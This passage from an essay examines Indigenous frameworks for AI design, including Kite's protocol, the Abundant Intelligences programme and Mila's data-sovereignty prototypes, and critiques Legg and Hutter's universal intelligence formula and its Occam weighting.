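| Make sure that the community needs a lodge | Explain why anyone needs the device |
| Offer tobacco when collecting the willows | Pay fair wages and restore the land |
| Wake the spirits of the stones with songs | Start the program |
| Hold a feast in honour of a new object's spirit | Name the device and announce it to everyone it affects |
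| Reuse the materials or return them to the earth | Design for repair, reuse and recycling |

Kite asks readers only to consider at what point they begin to respect things outside themselves, not to regard the computer as sacred. Much of the right-hand column would make sense to an engineer who didn't know what a sweat lodge was. The order of the steps may be the most useful part, because builders ask whether the thing is needed before anyone gathers materials, when they can still decide not to build it. "Making Kin with the Machines" had no such step.

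The standard for materials is extremely strict. Stover says people shouldn't take what they can't replace in a reasonable time, and should look elsewhere rather than wipe out a whole family of willows. Metal ores don't grow back as willows do, and Kite wants devices that use no new materials and, eventually, nothing from a mine. No manufacturer is close to making such devices. Kite concedes that some proposals need more research and others would require radical changes in how technology companies operate.

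### A helper at the ceremony

One of the five themes from the first workshop was "AI as skabe". *Skabe* is short for *oskabewis*, the Anishinaabe name for an unobtrusive ceremonial helper whom the community respects. The working group describes this as a middle ground between *Blade Runner*, in which artificial beings are slaves, and *Terminator*, in which they are tyrants. Lewis credits the idea to Anishinaabe participants and reports that they also discussed what people would owe such a helper in return.

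Ashley Cordes, a media scholar and member of the Coquille tribe, gives the most literal answer. Cordes's chapter describes AIs as needing a healthy "data diet", security and a comfortable temperature, and Cordes designed a shell necklace as a gift for one. Servers do need cooling to keep working, but it would take a further argument to show that letting one overheat wrongs it.

Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar, plans a helper that can refuse, an elder eel in virtual reality that gives lessons in Basque only when the season and the phase of the moon are right. If an experienced player tries to force a lesson, the eel shakes its head and leaves. If a player quits without the proper farewell, it may not appear next time. The eel at least behaves like a party to one of Deloria's agreements. But Brown decides what it refuses, so the player is learning to respect Basque protocol rather than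 a machine's wishes.

An AI that helps one group can tyrannize another. In a comic story by Michael Running Wolf, an independent Hawaiʻi requires visitors to wear a headset with an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The guide serves Hawaiian sovereignty very well, but it charges a retired American for every five seconds of English he speaks in public, monitors his brain activity during the history lesson and threatens to deport him. The theme of AI as skabe, or helper, covers what a community and its AI owe each other, but not what they owe outsiders.

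### Lewis's "Quartet"

In "Quartet", a sequence of poems with a prose explanation, Lewis imagines young Hawaiians who each grow up with three AIs and wear them as jewellery made from kukui nuts. AKO-akamai is built on love of the land, responsibility and family. It assumes abundance, and its first duty is to preserve that abundance for later generations. Aanissin draws on an account of the Blackfoot language by Little Bear and Ryan Heavy Head, and understands the world as events and flow instead of separate objects. Heʻe, modelled on an octopus, has eight mostly independent parts, which its centre can advise but not command.

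The three have different jobs. Aanissin looks at past, present and future together, and Heʻe translates Aanissin's findings for AKO-akamai. AKO-akamai then relates them to land and family and suggests what the child should do. Companies often run several models together too, but those models usually share much the same conception of the world, whereas Lewis wants them to differ in their basic concepts.

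The design has a weak point in the middle, where Heʻe has to leave out whatever AKO-akamai cannot understand, so the most foreign of Aanissin's ideas may never reach the child. Lewis also gives the AIs genealogies that let new ones draw on the experiences of older ones. Those experiences include somebody's childhood, and he doesn't say who may pass them on. "Quartet" is fiction and doesn't have to solve this, but anyone who tried to build the design would have to.

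### What an auditor could check

An outside auditor could check much of the guideline on data sovereignty. Records show who gave consent, where the data is stored and who has opened it. The auditor could also read the contract with the community, find out whether anyone in the community can stop a release, and trace at least part of the supply chain through invoices, energy bills and recycling records.

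An auditor couldn't check other parts of the guidelines. Minutes can confirm that a team met the elders six times, but not that the relationship was reciprocal. A designer can sign a statement about cultural assumptions without giving up any of them. No outside test exists for whether a community has given an AI the right place in its circle. Members of the community can judge these things, which fits the rule that systems be accountable to them first. But communities disagree among themselves, as the dinner party showed, and the guidelines don't specify whose judgement is final.

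The position paper also doesn't explain what to do when its guidelines conflict, and the group insists that no guideline outranks another. Suppose the best translation model for an endangered language runs only on a foreign company's servers. Using it may help the last speakers teach their grandchildren, but it sends their recordings abroad. The group leaves the choice to the community, which is reasonable, but the paper doesn't help a design team make it.

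A community's protocol can also conflict with the model a supplier already sells. Accountability to the community implies that the protocol should take precedence, but a community that rents a model can usually only change the software around it or stop using it. The Hua Kiʻi team changed what they could, called the rest a necessary compromise and hoped to train their own model later. They predicted that even a future version would always rely to some extent on English as a basis.

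### Data sovereignty in 2026

Some Indigenous technologists now deal with part of this conflict by running AI on their own machines. On 16 and 17 July 2026, the Montreal research institute Mila co-hosted its second Indigenous AI Gathering with Abundant Intelligences. According to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026), more than 230 people attended and over 600 watched online, and one of the main themes was data sovereignty, including the need for Indigenous-owned infrastructure.

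Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) describes six prototypes presented by First Nations, Inuit and Métis participants in a seven-week course. DataSov AI lets a community search its own records while keeping the data, the computing and the resulting model on a private network that the community owns. An auditor could test that by monitoring what leaves the network. visRecall, which teaches the Syilx Okanagan language, sorts material into three tiers, from sacred knowledge that never circulates to images open to everyone. It is sensible to restrict access in the database, because a database can reliably withhold a file, whereas a language model trained on sacred material might repeat it.

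Portage, a set of tools for Indigenous teachers, has a data governance policy as part of its architecture. In BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, its co-creator Ali Lang said the essential problem is where the data comes from and whether the community has consented. Beyond local storage, the geneticist Krystal Tsosie, who is Diné (Navajo), wants community members to set the research questions and the design to aim at benefiting the community. Tsosie said companies often use Indigenous health data to develop treatments that the same communities cannot afford.

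Neither Mila nor BetaKit credits the 2020 position paper for any of this. BetaKit instead mentions the First Nations principles of OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) and traces such standards to the Canadian government's long misuse of Indigenous people's data. However, Michael Running Wolf, who built the server side of Hua Kiʻi and spoke at the gathering, also co-founded Mila's programme on AI for First Languages.

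The prototypes were built in seven weeks, and nobody has yet shown that they work reliably in daily use. Local control solves only part of the problem. A community that downloads an open model can store its records locally, but, like the Hua Kiʻi team, it still inherits categories and training data that somebody else chose. It also needs hardware, which requires the mining and electricity that Kite worries about. *An Indigenous AI framework* (2026), a BetaKit newsletter, reports that the builders at Mila favoured smaller open-source models, which use less energy. It adds that the federal government, which wants Canada to adopt AI quickly, has given no concrete details of how it will ensure Indigenous data sovereignty.

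## What does Lewis think is wrong with AI's idea of intelligence, and what has the alternative produced?

Lewis's slogan is that AI has an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem. It implies that companies act too late when they respond to biased hiring software by collecting better data, adding a rule or appointing an ethics board. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) give the full argument in *Abundant intelligences*, and it is more qualified than the slogan. They blame AI's bias against non-white, non-male and non-Western people "in part" on Western rationalist theories of knowledge that exclude other ways of knowing.

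They find five assumptions built into computing systems:

- The user is an individual.
- That individual puts her own wellbeing first.
- Culture is a by-product of something more basic.
- Text can be separated from its context.
- Useful knowledge comes only from reasoning about means to an end.

The first two describe most consumer software fairly well, since it gives each person an account and is designed to please that person. The claim about text needs qualifying, because the engineers of language models do account for context. A model predicts each word from the words around it, but it usually has no information about who is in the room, what season it is or whether the listener may hear a particular story.

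Lewis told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that in his team's cultures, someone who rationally pursues self-serving goals would seem "selfish, foolish, not a good community member, and not intelligent". In the talk abstract *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, he attributes "selfish utilitarianism" to the person AI researchers have in mind. Utilitarians would object to the phrase because their theory counts everybody's welfare equally.

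Even a perfect epistemology would leave an ethical problem, because a company could understand exactly how a community keeps its knowledge and still take that knowledge without asking. The programme's rules on data sovereignty guard against this.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The paper's main target is a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they shared. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. They then wrote this as a formula:

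$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
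- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Sigma$ means that the weighted rewards are added up, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

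Suppose there were only two environments. One takes one bit to describe, so its weight is 0.5, and the other takes three bits, so its weight is 0.125. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.45. An agent with those scores reversed gets 0.3, because it did better in the environment with the lower weight.

Nobody can work out a true score, because the real sum has infinitely many environments and no program can calculate $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward". Engineers can't train a system on a score they can't compute, and Lewis and his co-authors say that most AI researchers don't worry about defining intelligence. They also don't trace any particular biased system back to Legg and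 Hutter, so the definition is better evidence of a common attitude than of what causes the bias.

### What the definition leaves out

Lewis and colleagues agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence depends on the interplay between an agent and its environment. But they object that Legg and Hutter's definition makes intelligence the property of one self-contained agent and ignores the web of relations every agent enters.

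This claim is too strong. The environment is everything outside the agent, so it can include relatives, rivals, laws and languages. Legg and Hutter write, "Naturally, culture is a part of the agent's environment." The formula also sets no limits on how an agent works internally, so a group such as a canoe crew could count as one.

The formula gives the agent no say over its goal. The reward is a number set from outside, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible. If the reward is for each fish caught, an agent that empties the reef may outscore one that leaves some for the neighbours, unless the reward also takes the neighbours into account. Legg and Hutter could reply that it can. Their agent isn't necessarily selfish, and they wanted to measure how capable it is, not how moral.

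The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. For Lewis, a thoroughly selfish agent isn't intelligent, while for Legg and Hutter it may be extremely intelligent. Their definition is worth keeping because anyone worried about a machine's power needs a measure that doesn't fall when the machine behaves badly. But a builder who calls capability "intelligence" may forget to ask what it is for, and Lewis is right to object to that.

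A better objection than the one in the paper is that the measure gives human communities almost no weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe therefore counts $2^{100}$ times less, and a human community would surely take far more than that. The sum includes culture, but a game of guessing coin tosses counts for vastly more. Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do reasonably well in many complex environments too, but doing badly at village life would hardly change its score.

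Lewis and his co-authors contrast Indigenous knowledge, which keeps the complexity of lived experience, with a Western preference for simple universal principles. Legg and Hutter's weights express that preference mathematically. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects this use of Occam's razor, but supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

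The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter argued that computation isn't the product of any specific culture, but they admitted that changing the machine can change which agent ranks higher. In the example above, a machine that swapped the two weights would give the first agent 0.3 and the second 0.45. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective", so Hutter undermined the neutrality he and Legg had claimed for their definition. The proof supports the more general point that somebody has to choose what counts as simple, although a reference machine is not a culture and the proof doesn't address bias against particular peoples.

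### The link to Linda Gottfredson

Lewis and his co-authors also criticize the definition's origins. They write that Legg and Hutter drew on a "mainstream" definition that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. It lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, but the same statement placed the average IQs of Black and Hispanic people below those of white people. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 didn't respond. According to the paper, 20 of the signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main backer of studies meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior.

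The paper is wrong to say that Legg and Hutter's conception "relies heavily" on this framework. Gottfredson's definition isn't among the ten from which Legg and Hutter drew their own. They discuss it afterwards, when they compare their definition with others, and explain that theirs doesn't require any particular list of abilities. Their formula doesn't include race, IQ scores or human populations.

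However, Legg and Hutter elsewhere cite Gottfredson as an authority for the claim that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing. They also say the 1994 statement "obviously" represents a fairly mainstream view, though only 40% of the researchers she approached had signed it.

An author's motives and funding matter when readers accept a claim on that author's authority, but much less when they can check the argument themselves. Neither the formula's truth nor the faults in its weights depend on its author's character.

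The paper takes a stronger historical argument from the philosopher Stephen Cave. He traces how people treated intelligence as one measurable quantity and used it to justify colonial rule and, in the eugenics movement, to decide who should have children. Legg and Hutter's total also puts every possible agent on one scale. They wanted it for comparing machines, but the history is a good reason to ask who will use such a scale, and on whom.

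Lewis and his co-authors think of intelligence as something that emerges from relations within a community and with the land and non-humans around it. By "abundant" they mean regeneration (leaving more for later generations than one takes), generosity and reciprocity. They don't offer a rival formula, and nobody could use their account to decide which of two programs is more intelligent. They might consider that an advantage, but it makes it harder to tell whether their alternative works.

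### The programme and its pods

Abundant Intelligences has funding until 28 February 2029. The funder puts the grant at "more than $22 million", consistent with the University of Hawaiʻi's figure.

The programme divides its work into three "axes". Integrations looks for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with the methods of AI researchers. Imaginaries develops future imaginaries and designs based on them. Intelligences applies Indigenous knowledge to technical problems and builds prototypes. All three continue throughout, but the focus is on Integrations in years one and two, Imaginaries in years three and four, and Intelligences in years five and six. The main period for prototypes therefore starts in March 2027.

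Local research groups, or "pods", do much of the work with nearby communities. The paper lists four:

| Pod | Base | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi | University of Lethbridge and Western University, Canada | AI that draws on Iroquois and Blackfoot stories to animate virtual environments |
| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina | University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu | Tools for deciding how to care for soil |
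| Aotearoa | Wellington and Palmerston North, New Zealand | AI centred on the *hapū*, the Māori kinship group |
| Wihanble S'a | Bard College, New York | Wearable devices guided by Lakota protocol, and art that a human dreamer makes with AI tools |

The pods are meant to let communities influence the technology itself, not just approve the finished product. According to Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues in *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, the Aotearoa pod will travel to *marae*, the communal spaces of particular tribes, for *wānanga* (intensive discussions). These could change a system's underlying design to suit local customs.

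### Hawaiian soil

The Hawaiian pod has one of the most concrete plans. It builds on Arista's ʻĀIna, the pun on the Hawaiian word for land, and treats soil health as a model for Indigenous AI. Lewis and his co-authors say that existing AI tools for agriculture focus on "extractive productivity". The pod instead wants to support reciprocal relationships between people and soil, starting from *aloha ʻāina*, reverence for a living landscape, and *ʻāina momona*, the deliberate cultivation of abundance.

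The pod plans to combine Western soil data with what Hawaiian cultural practices record about the history of a landscape and its ties to other landscapes. It would display both together on surrounding screens, turn some of the data into physical objects, and build tools that help people make decisions. The team includes experts in ancestral farming, soil science, computer science and neuroscience.

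The programme has six working steps, which can overlap. For a soil project, they might go like this:

1. **Understand.** The team listens to people who know the land and earns their trust.
2. **Imagine.** Growers, artists and engineers work out what a good tool would do.
3. **Formalize.** They put the relevant knowledge into a form that a machine can read, such as a map of where a crop used to thrive.
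4. **Develop.** Engineers build the data sets, models and algorithms.
5. **Implement.** The team tests a prototype, and knowledge-holders correct it.
6. **Integrate.** The community makes the tool part of its ordinary practice.

Formalizing Indigenous knowledge for computers is difficult. Lewis and his co-authors criticise engineers for favouring whatever is easy to compute, and note that much Indigenous knowledge resides in stories, songs and dance. But a computer can only use a chant about a valley once it has been turned into data, which may leave out the singer, the occasion and the right to sing it. They hope to preserve the integrity of the knowledge and ask knowledge-holders to check the models. These checks should catch some losses, but they can't guarantee that every important part of a chant has a digital equivalent.

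A tool that recommends one decision over another also needs a measure of which is better. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the pod would replace a reward for this year's yield with a reward for the long-term health of soil and people. This would be a real improvement to the goal, but it would leave the definition of intelligence unchanged. The pod could depart further from Legg and Hutter by having the machine show people the land's history and leaving the judgement to them.

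Researchers could test the idea fairly easily by comparing fields where growers used the tool with similar fields where they didn't, measuring the soil over several seasons, and asking the growers and their neighbours whether the land was in a better state. The paper reports no such results.

### Results so far

Most of what the programme has published describes plans. Some time after the paper appeared online in October 2024, Lewis said in The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI* that the team had spent most of the previous year "putting the plumbing in place" by hiring staff and writing policies. The Concordia team had six people and planned to grow to ten. Many members had also spent about two weeks in New Zealand, getting to know one another and talking about research.

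The six prototypes that Mila described in 2026 came from its own course. None of these accounts describes a finished system from a pod, a trial with users or a measured reduction in bias, although a pod may have published such results elsewhere. The schedule partly explains this, but after more than three and a half years, these public accounts contain no evidence that Indigenous theories of knowledge produce less biased AI.

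In Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, Lewis suggests a more technical benefit. Communities share far less data on ethical terms than companies scrape from the internet, so the pods have to look for methods that work with little data. Those methods could help other researchers who study small languages. This benefit is plausible even if the larger theory about intelligence is wrong.

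In these interviews, Lewis talks mainly about who builds AI and whose data they use, rather than alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The joint paper comes closest to discussing alignment in its plans for systems of many interacting agents, which would pursue goals based on consensus, with people guiding their training so that they incorporate "human needs and values". That is surprisingly close to the human-centred language that Lewis and his earlier co-authors objected to in Ito's manifesto.

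Lewis and colleagues say the biggest risk is that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing will prove too difficult, or won't change AI as they hope. They also expect trouble maintaining relations among so many communities, and hard discussions about which knowledge the pods may share. Many communities distrust researchers, with good reason, because earlier researchers took traditional knowledge and used it at the communities' expense. The team plans agreements under which communities keep the rights to their knowledge, receive any benefits directly and share decisions about its use.

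They add that even disappointing results would leave behind a research network, more Indigenous people trained in AI and new ways of handling data. This is a fair defence of the grant, but it doesn't help anyone test their theory of why AI is biased, because they don't say what result would count against it.

### Refuse AI or build it?

Some critics would rather not build AI at all. Lewis and his co-authors cite one of them, Dan McQuillan, when discussing AI's environmental costs. Niigaan Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses other people's ideas and creations without their consent. This argument is strongest against models trained on scraped text, and much weaker against a model that a community trains on recordings it chose to share. But a pod with very little data may be tempted to start from somebody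 else's general model, and Sinclair's objection would then apply again.

The paper responds that staying out of AI gives existing elites more power, because mainstream research will continue unchanged if nobody offers an alternative. Lewis told The Eastern Door, "We're not boosters," and said AI "is going to happen" whether or not Indigenous people take part. He would rather fight to be included or, better still, build an alternative.

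This reply rests on two predictions: that AI will spread anyway, and that Indigenous participation will change it. The second is much less certain. The programme lists 48 co-investigators and collaborators, who may have little influence on the largest companies. Those companies could point to such projects as proof that they had listened, so taking part can strengthen elites too.

In *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell (2026) object to the assumption that people will inevitably adopt AI. They asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they encounter AI in everyday life, and found limited trust and a willingness to refuse it. But a family that avoids chatbots still can't stop a government agency from using an algorithm to make decisions about them. A discussion of the findings on longform.social mentions concerns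 about bias in health, policing and child protection. People subject to such decisions need somebody who understands the system well enough to challenge it, which is a good argument for the programme's training, though not necessarily for building more AI.

Carlson and Worrell also used AI to create an "Elder" as a provocation. Participants strongly resisted the idea, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Indigenous Perspectives on AI Highlight Deep Concerns Over Accountability, Trust, and Power* (2026). They emphasised that Elders have relationships and responsibilities in their communities as well as knowledge. The researchers also warn that AI may bypass "reciprocal and culturally grounded relationships", in a passage that longform.social quotes.

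This is awkward for Lewis because he proposes to fix AI by making it more relational, and a machine that seems to take part in relationships could displace the people who actually do. But an Elder has authority that a helper lacks, so someone could reject an AI Elder and still accept the modest ceremonial helper imagined at the 2019 workshops.

A person can also reject the companies but still use the technology. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who thinks data should remain in Māori hands. In the Māori frameworks Craig discusses, information is a living *taonga*, or treasure, which people look after rather than own. Craig objects to handing it to large technology companies that "don't care about us". A pod could meet that objection by running its own models, as DataSov AI is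 designed to do.
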